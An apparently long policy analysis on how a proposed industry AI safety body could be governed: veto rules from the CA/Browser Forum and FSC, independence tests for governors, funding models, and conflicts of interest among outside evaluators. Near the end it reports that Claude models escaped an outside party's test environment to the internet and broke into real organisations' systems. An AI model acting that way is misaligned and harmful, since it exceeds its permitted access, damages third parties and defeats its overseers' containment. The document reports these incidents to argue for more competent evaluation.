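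In September 2019, members of the CA/Browser Forum voted on a proposal from Google to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about one year. Its sponsors argued that issuers kept making mistakes, and that a mistake could take up to four and a half years to disappear, because an issuer could reuse old checks for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825. Shorter certificates mean more work for the issuers' customers, who have to replace them more often. All seven browser makers voted yes, but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstaining, and the proposal failed (*Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). It would also have failed if all the votes had been counted together, by 20 to 18.

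Apple undid the issuers' victory five months later. At a meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, it announced that from that September its software would stop accepting new certificates with a life of more than 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that Google said it supported the move. Issuers could hardly sell certificates that iPhones would reject, and later that year the Forum wrote the same limit into its own requirements.

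By April 2025 the issuers had stopped resisting shorter certificate lifetimes. A plan to cut the maximum in stages, to 47 days in 2029, passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted also supported it (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). Better software for replacing certificates automatically probably helped, but the issuers also knew from 2020 that browser makers could impose a shorter limit even if they lost the vote.

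Browser makers have also used their veto. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot FORUM-11* (2020) proposed a working group for certificates that secure email. It failed in February 2020 because Apple, Google and Microsoft voted no, while three issuers voted yes and one abstained. The browser makers objected mostly to the group's charter, including how a member could lose its place. The sponsors redrafted the charter, and the Forum now publishes requirements for email certificates. A veto can therefore be useful when the side holding it wants a proposal improved.

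The issuers' veto was weak because the browser makers had power outside the Forum. Independent governors of an AI body would have no such power, since they have no product to withhold. If the industry governors vetoed a strict testing rule, the independents could complain in public, but they could not stop anyone from using a model that had not passed the test. A large cloud provider, or the US government as a buyer, could come closer to what Apple did by refusing such models. Google and Microsoft run large clouds, but they also build models, so they might not want to.

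### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose tree logo appears on paper and furniture, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the voting power, however many members it has. According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion at the general assembly needs two-thirds of all votes by weight and more than half in every chamber. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part, so a chamber could in theory block a motion if enough of its members didn't vote. If too few take part, the organisers can extend the voting period.

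FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) bars the board and staff from changing a motion once the members have passed it. Its rules on absent voters are looser than FINRA's. One member can carry the votes of up to five organisations and any number of individuals, which helps whichever side is better organised.

At the assembly in Bali in October 2022, members voted on Motion 30, a proposal for a system to track wood volumes through the whole supply chain. Its supporters wanted to stop traders from passing off uncertified wood as certified. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, the motion won 74% of the total vote, including 90% of the environmental chamber, but the economic chamber voted 54% to 46% against it. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that it failed, without giving figures. Since each chamber has a third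 of the votes, the economic chamber's "no" votes, which blocked the motion, came to 18% of the total.

Earthsight, a group that campaigns against illegal logging, sees this as an industry veto that makes the label worthless. Earthsight also lists a motion to require companies advertising a particular FSC certificate to handle some FSC-certified wood. It failed the same way, winning 69% overall while 74% of the economic chamber opposed it.

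At the same meeting, the social and environmental chambers vetoed a proposal from a member of FSC's board to change the grounds and procedure for expelling members. Earthsight feared that FSC would use the change against critics. In the economic chamber, 73% voted for the proposal. A body that certifies AI auditors could also be tempted to expel critics, and requiring a double majority for expulsions would protect a member that had criticised the rest.

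FSC's three chambers can agree on difficult questions. In Bali, all three voted by large majorities to let FSC certify some plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020, which it had long refused to do. FSC also pushes members to bargain before they vote. In 2025, it allowed late changes to a motion only if at least ten members from each chamber supported them. An AI body could encourage similar bargaining by requiring one industry governor and one independent governor to sponsor each rule.

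Chambers work only if members are assigned to the right one. A company could weaken the environmental chamber by getting friendly organisations into it. FSC's 2025 *Motions Outcomes* includes a successful motion on how to assign new members. For an AI body, hard cases to assign would include a university laboratory that depends on developers' grants and a cloud company that also trains models.

### Letting the independents decide alone

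If the independents could adopt safety rules without the industry governors, a strict rule would pass 94% of the time in the model, and the industry could no longer get its way by winning over one person. The industry governors could still speak, see the drafts and vote on everything else, including the budget. The arrangement might also help with competition law, because it is harder to accuse rivals of agreeing on a rule they had no vote on. It would not remove the risk, because the rivals would still have agreed to follow whatever the independents decided.

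The main difficulty is that members can leave. Unlike a brokerage in FINRA, a developer could quit SAFA the day after a vote it disliked, taking its dues and test results with it. The independents would know this, and would probably soften a rule if Google or OpenAI threatened to leave over it. The industry would then still have an informal veto, held by the biggest members instead of a majority. Timber companies can similarly switch to a rival label if they find FSC too strict.

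The founders could make leaving slower by requiring a year's notice, during which a departing member must still follow the rules, in addition to a funding commitment like the Frontier Model Forum's. They could also limit the independents' power to a short list of subjects, such as tests for biological and cyber risks and deadlines for reporting incidents, so that companies know roughly what they are agreeing to. The industry governors might be allowed to send a rule back once, with written reasons, after which the independents could adopt it anyway. This would delay the rule by a few weeks but would catch bad drafting.

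Members leaving is less of a problem for a body with a supervisor, because the law can make its rules binding on everyone. Thomas's design includes such a law, but passing a rule still takes a majority of the whole board, and the independents are often one vote short. He relies on the supervisor to write a rule when the board will not. SAFA has no supervisor, so its founders have more reason to let independents pass rules without other members' votes, but they will find it harder to keep members who dislike the result.

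## Deciding which people count as independent

Extra votes for independent governors help only if those governors are actually independent of the companies. The label doesn't guarantee this, since the Frontier Model Forum labeled four company appointees as independent on its tax return. A board that reserves seats for independents therefore needs its own test of who may fill them, and someone to apply it.

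### The usual tests

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most directors of the companies it lists to be independent. NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* combines bright-line rules, which a fixed number or fact settles, with a judgement-based test, which states an aim and leaves someone to decide each case. A director fails the main bright-line rules if, within the last three years:

- the company employed her, or employed a close relative as an executive;
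- she or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months, leaving out directors' fees and pensions;
- her current employer did business with the company worth more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater.

A director's close relatives include her in-laws and anyone who shares her home, apart from domestic staff. If she passes the independence tests, the board must still decide that she has no "material relationship" with the company.

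These rules exclude recent employees, well-paid consultants and executives' spouses, but they leave some large gaps. A relative's salary doesn't count unless the relative is an executive, so a director's husband could earn $1 million a year as an engineer at the company. The business limit is loose for both very small and very large employers. A director could work for a consultancy that gets half of its $2 million revenue from the company, or for a cloud provider with $100 billion in revenue that sells the company $2 billion of computing a year, and still count as independent. The rules don't cover friends or former colleagues.

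The numbers are partly conventions. In 2006 the SEC raised the level at which companies must disclose dealings with insiders from $60,000 to $120,000. According to Hamilton (2008), NYSE then raised its own limit from $100,000 to match, so that it could check compliance more easily. That reason is unrelated to how much money it takes to sway a director. The three-year look-back period was a compromise. NYSE first proposed five years and shortened the period before the rules took effect, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*. Thomas estimates that the engineers an AI body would need earn roughly $1 million a year, which makes $120,000 about six weeks' salary.

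FINRA relies more on judgement. FINRA's *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS* counts a governor as industry if she has been an officer, employee or controlling person of a brokerage within the past year. Stoltmann and Edwards point out that a public governor must also have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage. That phrase can cover arrangements nobody thought to list, but honest people can disagree about what is material. The Nasdaq stock exchange sets a numerical limit for some of the same cases. For example, professional services to a brokerage's staff count against a director if they bring in 20% or more of her professional income. A lawyer who earns $2 million a year could make $380,000 this way and stay under the limit.

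These look-back periods are all cooling-off periods, or required gaps between working for a company and judging it. They give old loyalties time to fade and stop a company from moving an employee straight into an independent seat. They don't address the conflict of a governor who hopes to work for the company next year. Addressing it requires a cooling-off period after she leaves the board, which is harder to enforce and much more expensive for her.

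### Do independent directors act independently?

Three studies of American companies compared the label "independent" with how boards behave. None is about AI or industry bodies, but the companies studied used independence tests much like the NYSE's.

Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at 100 of the largest companies from 1996 to 2005. They recorded whether the two had attended the same university, served in the military, come from the same region, trained in the same discipline, worked in the same industry or shared a connection through a third person. They counted a director with at least two of these ties as socially dependent. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives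 less, and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

This doesn't prove that friendship raised anyone's pay, since a powerful chief executive may get both friendly directors and a large salary. The measure is also crude, because two people from the same university may never have met. It would be nearly useless in AI, because most technical experts share a discipline and an industry with the head of every lab and so would not count as independent.

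A company can also choose someone who has no ties to it but already admires it. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Analysts publish their recommendations, so their opinions before the appointment are on record. Of the future directors' recommendations, 82% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for other analysts. The future directors had also performed worse than their peers as analysts, so the companies don't seem to have picked them for their insight.

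Few analysts become directors, and those who do may be unusual. Still, this is the most worrying of the three results for an AI body, because no rule about money, family or past employment would have excluded these analysts. If developers help choose the independent governors, they can pick candidates who have written favorably about the developers' safety reports.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office and so might owe her their seats. Across about 1,500 listed companies from 1996 to 2010, these directors filled nearly half the board on average. Boards with a higher share of them were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results and paid her more. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how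 closely a board monitored her than the usual count of independent directors.

A chief executive who stays a long time will see most of the board replaced, and she may have stayed because she is good at her job. The study controls for length of service, but it can't remove every such difference. The analogy is still uncomfortable for SAFA, because the founding companies would presumably choose the first independent governors, who would all owe their seats to the companies they judge.

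The analogy is weaker in one way, because a company's directors judge one chief executive, while the governors of a shared body judge several rival companies. A friend of Anthropic's management might be lenient with Anthropic and strict with Google.

### Ties that corporate tests were not built for

The NYSE's independence rules fit a safety body least well on share ownership. Even a large shareholding does not disqualify a director, because the rules are meant to ensure independence from management, and a director who owns shares has a reason to protect the other owners. A member of a safety body who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to avoid rules that cost the company money. At Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation, a former employee who kept 0.001% of the company has shares worth about $13 million, and would lose about $650,000 if a strict rule cut the share price by 5%.

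The same difference affects the White House accord. According to CNA, its signatories will aim to have an "independent committee" of each board review compliance. If they use the stock-exchange meaning of "independent", people with large holdings in the company can sit on that committee.

Academics usually have different ties to developers. A developer may pay for a professor's students or give her laboratory free use of its models. The NYSE doesn't count contributions to tax-exempt organisations as business payments, although a company must disclose large gifts to one that an independent director helps run. Free access may matter more than money. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that developers currently grant outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time. A researcher who studies unreleased models could lose access to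 them by voting against a developer's interests, and a check of her finances wouldn't reveal that risk.

A donor can create a tie that is even harder to see. The investor Jaan Tallinn contributed to the AI Safety Fund and also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This is not improper, and people who worry about AI have often funded both safety research and the companies they considered careful. But a governor whose salary comes from a charity with such a donor has an indirect interest in the company, and a test that covers only payments from the company would miss it.

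Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to another organisation, are easier to spot. Thomas wants borrowed engineers to keep the drafting committees' knowledge current, but such an engineer knows she will be back at her company next year. To balance this, he would hire full-time staff who report to the board, and he expects them to become loyal to the body itself. A bright-line rule can easily keep borrowed engineers off the board, but independence tests for board members usually don't apply to the people who write the drafts.

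Some labs have their own oversight boards, whose members are supposed to be independent of the lab. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the trustees hold no financial stake and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. CNA reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October and that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, is also a trustee. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and oversees its safety work. The foundation held shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025.

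It isn't obvious whether someone in one of these posts should count as independent at a shared body. She has experience questioning a developer and may have no money at stake, but she also has a duty to one company's mission and knows things about that company that its rivals don't. FINRA doesn't count a brokerage's independent directors as industry on that ground alone. An AI body that copied this exception would not automatically classify an Anthropic trustee or an OpenAI Foundation director as industry, but someone would still have to decide whether the relationship was material.

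The hope of a future job at a developer may be the most common tie, and it leaves no record until the person takes the job. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make testing AI a profession instead of a step toward a job at a lab. A two-year ban on joining a developer would do this most directly. At the salaries Thomas mentions, the ban could cost a technical expert up to $2 million, so the body would have to pay her during the ban or accept that many good people will turn down the role.

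### Composition drift

A governor can pass every independence test when she joins and fail a year later, even if her own behaviour doesn't change. Her husband might join a lab, a developer might buy the firm she works for, or shares that were worth little when she joined might become valuable after the company goes public. Nguyen and colleagues describe concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where changes in public governors' conflicts of interest can gradually shift the board's attention away from the public.

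Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and took a job at Anthropic while he was still its chair. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the safeguards meant to manage the conflict had been in place for five days when he left ARIA, and members of parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the arrangement. An independence test at his appointment could not have caught the conflict, because it did not exist yet.

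A new tie that sways one independent governor can have a large effect when the independents hold a narrow majority. In the earlier model, the board had five independents and four industry governors. A strict rule needed the support of all five independents, each of whom had an 80% chance of supporting it, so it passed 33% of the time. If a new tie cuts one independent's chance to 20%, the rule passes only 8% of the time (0.8⁴ × 0.2), even though the board still lists five independents.

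The simplest protection is to repeat the test every year and require governors to report changes at once. The body must also decide what happens when a governor stops being independent. NYSE allows a grace period on the committee that sets executives' pay. A member who stops being independent for reasons outside her control may stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first, as long as most of the committee is still independent. A grace period is sensible when a merger creates the conflict, but immediate departure seems fairer for a governor who chose to take a job at a lab. The rules should say so before a case arises, so that governors don't have to argue about a colleague.

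### Four candidates and two tests

Suppose a shared body is considering four candidates under two tests. The bright-line test applies NYSE's fixed limits to every member company. Under the judgement-based test, a committee with no members from the companies checks that a candidate has no tie that a well-informed outsider would expect to influence her votes.

| Candidate | Bright-line test | Judgement-based test |
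|---|---|---|
| An engineer who left a developer four years ago and still owns $13 million of its shares | Passes | Fails unless she sells |
| A professor whose group gets $600,000 a year in grants and free access to unreleased models from one developer | Passes | Probably fails |
| A safety researcher who resigned from a developer two years ago, sold her shares and has criticised it since | Fails | Probably passes |
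| A retired banking regulator with no ties to AI | Passes | Passes |

The engineer passes the bright-line test because NYSE does not count her shares and her job ended more than three years ago. The professor also passes, because the grants are gifts to a university and would fall under the $1 million limit even if they counted. The researcher fails because she left her employer too recently, although she has given up her financial interest and shown that she is willing to disagree with the company.

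Better fixed rules would correct two of these results. The body could ban holding shares in any member company and limit grants, counting the value of free access toward the limit. A rule that admits the researcher is harder to write, because people could easily fake a condition such as "has criticised the company".

The judgement-based test gives more sensible answers here, but only because of who applies it. A committee that included the companies might decide that the researcher holds a grudge and that the professor is merely well informed. This is a realistic concern, since the NYSE lets a company's own board decide which ties are "material". Even an honest committee could disagree about the professor, and she could not know the outcome before applying.

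A body could use the fixed rules as a minimum and let the committee reject people who pass them, but never admit people who fail. This is close to what NYSE does, and it would have excluded the engineer and the professor. The researcher would have to wait another year, which seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that nobody can persuade the committee to waive.

### The people reported as candidates for SAFA

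No one has announced any appointments at SAFA. The names in circulation come from The Information's September report, and 李 adds that the group may no longer be considering all of them. ETV Bharat, citing the same report, writes that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, about becoming chief executive.

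Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, as the reported shortlist for chair. Krishnan has also worked in venture capital. A test that counted shares would require knowing each candidate's investments, while NYSE's fixed rules would not. SAFA has not published any test.

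Beth Barnes, one of two researchers reported as possible scientific advisers, founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If she took the post, she would be advising a body that plans to set qualifications for auditors, which could include METR. She would therefore have an institutional interest even if nobody paid her.

The other is Paul Christiano, whose ties are unusually well documented. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised CAISI, the US government's testing office. In September he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his work as a government adviser.

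Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A rule against current board seats would exclude him, but a three-year rule about employment would not, because he left OpenAI's staff five years ago. A judgement-based test would have to weigh his formal role at one developer against his public record of warning about all of them. That test might not apply to him anyway, since an adviser has no vote.

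### The case for looser tests

Strict independence tests exclude many of the people who understand the subject. Nguyen and colleagues say that the scarcest resource for a new body is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A ban on shares, a limit on grants and a three-year gap may together leave few candidates who have recently seen how a frontier model is built.

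People in this field also commonly move between labs, research institutes and government. The website of GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, lists its founder, Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who helped to found the institute, worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records her promotion in September. If the government had refused to appoint anyone who had worked at a lab, it would have gone without her experience.

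Some evidence suggests that outsiders who don't understand the business do more harm than good. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that new American rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could learn about the business easily and got worse where they couldn't. Because the rules required the change, the result is less likely to reflect well-run companies choosing better boards. The study measured profits and share prices, so it provides little direct evidence about safety. But frontier AI is about as hard for an outsider to learn as any business, and a governor who can't follow the test results will have to trust whoever explains them, often a developer.

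The retired banking regulator in the example passes both tests, but on her first day she may not know whether a month of testing is excessive or far too short. She could learn, particularly with help from staff who report to the board rather than to the companies. Since Thomas's governors would not draft the rules, she would need to know only enough about AI to question an expert.

A shared safety body could set different independence tests for different jobs. Governors, who vote, could face strict rules on shares, grants and future employment. The technical committees could include people with ties, as long as everyone knew what the ties were. This would keep most of the knowledge inside the body while giving the final decision to people with a smaller personal stake, though a committee that controls the drafts can still narrow the governors' choices.

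Some experts could also give up their ties. A former employee can sell her shares, but she may then owe a large tax bill. US government officials who have to sell investments because of a conflict of interest can often postpone that tax, but governors of a private body cannot. SAFA could offer to cover part of the cost. A professor can't sell her laboratory's access to a model, so it would probably be better to give her access that the developer can't withdraw.

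## Funding, and the independence of outside evaluators

A governor who owns no shares in the industry and has never worked in it can still find it hard to vote against a company that pays a third of her staff's wages. Outside evaluators are even more exposed to this pressure, because most are small and only a few companies build frontier models.

### How money becomes influence

A funder that is able to leave puts pressure on a body even if it never threatens to. Suppose a shared body spends $60 million a year and one member supplies $20 million of it. If that member dislikes a proposed test, the director has to weigh the test against losing a third of the budget. FINRA is much better protected from this pressure. It has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI body could begin with a handful, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out.

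A developer that chooses its own evaluator can influence the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators judge a borderline model independently, and each has a 50% chance of failing it. If the developer can sound out all three before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the developer chose an evaluator at random, the model would have a 50% chance of passing.

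Even after an evaluator has the job, the hope of repeat business gives it a financial reason to soften its report. In a made-up example, suppose a client pays $2 million a year and would normally stay for five more years, making the relationship worth $10 million. If a harsh report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the evaluator $3 million on average. A softened report might have a 5% chance of coming to light and costing $20 million in lost work, or $1 million on average. Plenty of evaluators would write the harsh report anyway because they care about safety, but they would do so at their own expense.

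Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. AI evaluators are not yet that dependent on the companies they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The developers' share could grow quickly as laws start to require audits and customers start to ask for them, since donors are unlikely to pay for a service that rich companies have to buy.

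### Dues, levies and neutral money

The Frontier Model Forum appears to charge its members equal dues, so with six members, none provides more than a sixth of the budget. Equal dues are affordable while the budget is $3 million. With a budget of $60 million, each member would owe $10 million, which would be a small expense for Google but might be more than a start-up could pay.

Dues based on revenue are easier on small members but make the body more dependent on large ones. The table shows six imaginary members sharing a $60 million budget. In the last column, no member may pay more than 25% of the budget, and the others make up the difference in proportion to their revenue.

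| Member's share of the group's revenue | Equal dues | Dues by revenue | Dues by revenue with a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10m | $30m | $15m |
| 30% | $10m | $18m | $15m |
| 10% | $10m | $6m | $15m |
| 5% | $10m | $3m | $7.5m |
| 3% | $10m | $1.8m | $4.5m |
| 2% | $10m | $1.2m | $3m |

The cap halves what the body would lose if its biggest member left. It also makes the third company pay as much as the first, which has five times its revenue. With hundreds of members, each would pay little of the extra cost, but with six it falls on a few smaller competitors, who could reasonably complain that they are subsidising Google. A reserve might protect the body better. To replace its largest payer's dues for two years, this body would need $60 million under plain revenue-based dues, $30 million under the cap and $20 million under equal dues.

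Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power instead of the developers. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so the levy would also cover foreign and open models running on American machines, and no developer would pay enough to have much leverage over the body. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, as a percentage of spending on computing, to keep the levy from underfunding the body or growing without limit. On $400 billion of spending, a rate of 0.02% would raise $80 million, all of which would go to salaries if the body hired about 80 engineers at the pay Thomas expects.

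Much of the levy would still come from companies that build models, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell a large part of the world's cloud computing. The levy would have to cover the computing that Google uses itself, or Google would have an advantage over rivals that rent. But the levy would be compulsory, so a provider couldn't withhold it over a test it disliked, and it matters less that a few companies would pay most of it. They would have to lobby Congress for a lower rate, which is slower and more public than phoning the director. The body's independence from its funders would come partly from relying more on government, because the supervisor would approve its budget. SAFA couldn't copy this arrangement without a law.

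Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work by funding source. Only neutral money, with none from AI companies, could fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry money would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps built through MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, for example, pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

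The plan applies its strictest rule to writing specifications, which costs less than running tests because it takes far less computing. The source of the neutral money is less clear. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its grants would not qualify, and a strict reading would also rule out donors who made their fortunes by investing in AI. That leaves other charities and government. The UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year from the British government, according to Brundage and colleagues, so public money on this scale is possible, but ministers would be involved.

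Funders can also influence evaluations through the tools they pay for. If the labs fund excellent tests of biological knowledge and poor tests of deception, evaluators will learn much more about models' biological knowledge than about their deception, even if nobody has changed the specifications. To avoid this, the labs could pay for the tools but let the people who write the specifications decide which ones to build.

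### A pooled fund that hires the evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. The companies would set this up before their first disaster. German business owners did something similar after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone. More than 20 of them founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection companies that now check cars and medical devices.

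Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. The paper compares this with what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Because the contribution is a percentage, the fund would grow with the companies' spending.

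But capital spending is a poor base for the charge. A company that builds its own data centres records the cost as capital spending, while one that rents computing usually records it as an operating cost and would pay much less. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, much of it for future years. A charge of 0.05% on that sum would come to about $260 million, but a charge on capital spending could miss most of the sum. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, has a better definition for this purpose because it counts spending on AI development whether a company treats it as an expense or as an investment.

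With a pooled fund, the developer in the earlier examples could no longer pick the most lenient of three evaluators or end a $2 million contract after a harsh report. The evaluator would depend on the fund instead. If the companies control the fund, they could together stop hiring a strict evaluator, which would hurt it more than losing one client. The AI Safety Fund began with an outside administrator and ended up under the Forum's own management, so companies could come to control a pooled fund without anyone planning it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a pooled levy to be kept at arm's length from the companies.

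Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also rotate evaluators away from a company after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliated. Rotation may be difficult for now. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators employ only a few hundred people worldwide on frontier AI safety, and the organisations focus on different dangers, such as biology at SecureBio and deception at Apollo Research. If only one or two organisations can do a particular test well, the fund would have no one to replace them with.

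Nobody has tried a pooled fund of this kind on frontier AI. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where a similar change made reports more accurate. Brundage and colleagues consider the general evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend one, although they think even a small levy could greatly increase the number of evaluators.

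### Fee caps when there are few clients

A shared body could also let developers pay evaluators but limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer. A 2014 EU regulation sets such a limit for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. The committee must consider having a second auditor review the work. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm may continue, for two more years at most.

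An EU auditor can go over 15% for some time before it has to give up the client. If an AI body used the same figure as an immediate ban, its rule would be much stricter than the EU's.

An evaluator that earns $3 million from one lab, $2 million from a second and $1 million from a third, and receives $2 million in grants, has an income of $8 million. The labs' shares are 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%. To bring the largest client's share down to 15% without doing less work for that lab, the evaluator would need a total income of $20 million. If the other two labs' payments stayed the same, its income from other sources would have to rise from $2 million to $14 million.

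The evaluator could also do less work for the labs. If each of the three labs may provide at most 15% of its income, together they may provide at most 45%, and the $2 million in grants must make up at least 55%. This limits total income to about $3.6 million, so the labs' fees fall from $6 million to about $1.6 million. The evaluator is more independent by this measure, but it does about a quarter as much testing.

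If an evaluator has *n* lab clients and the cap is *c*, the labs can supply no more than *n* × *c* of its income. An evaluator whose only income is lab fees therefore needs at least seven clients under a 15% cap and ten under a 10% cap. If such an evaluator worked for all six members of the Frontier Model Forum at equal fees, it would get 16.7% of its income from each and still exceed the EU limit.

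Brundage and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. They also note that an evaluator could meet the usual cap of 10% or 15% by working for other AI companies or selling other services. That would favour large accounting and consulting firms, which can easily pass a cap without being independent. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered much more to the Houston partners who looked after the account. A cap for AI evaluators should probably also apply to the share of the lead auditor's own work that comes from the client.

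American tax law also discourages charities from depending on a few large donors. A charity can qualify as publicly supported by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public or from government. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, but government grants and most grants from other publicly supported charities count in full. The charity may still accept larger gifts. If it fails both this test and a more lenient one that starts at 10%, it usually becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and whose donors get less generous tax treatment.

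A charity that relied on private donors would need at least 17 to reach one-third this way. Six AI companies could together count for no more than 12%, even if they paid for everything. A developer-funded body would therefore find this test harder to meet than the 15% rule, but it could keep one very large donor if it had enough small ones. The test also excludes most of a charity's service fees, so it would not detect an evaluator's dependence on paid contracts.

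With so few developers, a 15% threshold would be more useful as a warning than as a ban. An evaluator that exceeded it could publish the figure and have a second evaluator check its work for that client. The shared body could tighten the rule if more developers reached the frontier.

### Safeguards for accredited evaluators

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest set of rules for AI auditors. Several of the paper's nearly fifty authors work for organisations that would probably carry out the audits, so its call for more auditing is unsurprising. However, its rules would constrain those organisations quite tightly.

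Under the proposal, the person who leads an audit could hold no shares in the company. Other members of the team could, if they disclosed them, because excluding everyone with shares might leave too few experts. A recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit but could not lead it. A firm might still appoint a respectable leader as a front while a subcontractor with closer ties did the real work. To guard against this, the leader would have to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved audits in finance.

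An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings, and auditing firms would keep audits separate from consulting. Public registers would list conflicts of interest, and people moving in either direction between an auditor and a company it audits would face a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms. The auditor would choose its own methods and could widen its inquiry if it found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors at fixed points, with its comments on the record, but could not train its models on the auditor's questions without permission.

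An auditor paid a fixed fee still hopes for the next contract, as the paper points out. The paper gives particular attention to having insurers or regulators pay. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report. This works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, since an insurer can't lose more than it owns. The paper also calls for progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, the six signatories will each hire their own auditor by the same date.

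Some of the rules already exist in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, founded in December 2025. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose methods. It also provides minimum terms for contracts with developers. The evaluators wrote these terms themselves, so developers had no chance to weaken them, but a developer can still hire an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

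SAFA could close that gap by certifying only evaluators that follow AEF-1 and requiring its members to use them. But while an evaluator that angers one developer today loses one client, it might lose all its clients at once if SAFA's founding companies could withdraw its certificate, and a cap on fees would not prevent that. Brundage and colleagues propose that a separate non-profit accredit and inspect auditors, with government giving final approval to its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

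Accreditation has to cover competence as well as independence, because an entirely independent evaluator can still run a test that isn't secure. After OpenAI disclosed the behaviour of its agents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had escaped to the internet from an outside party's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems.

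### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

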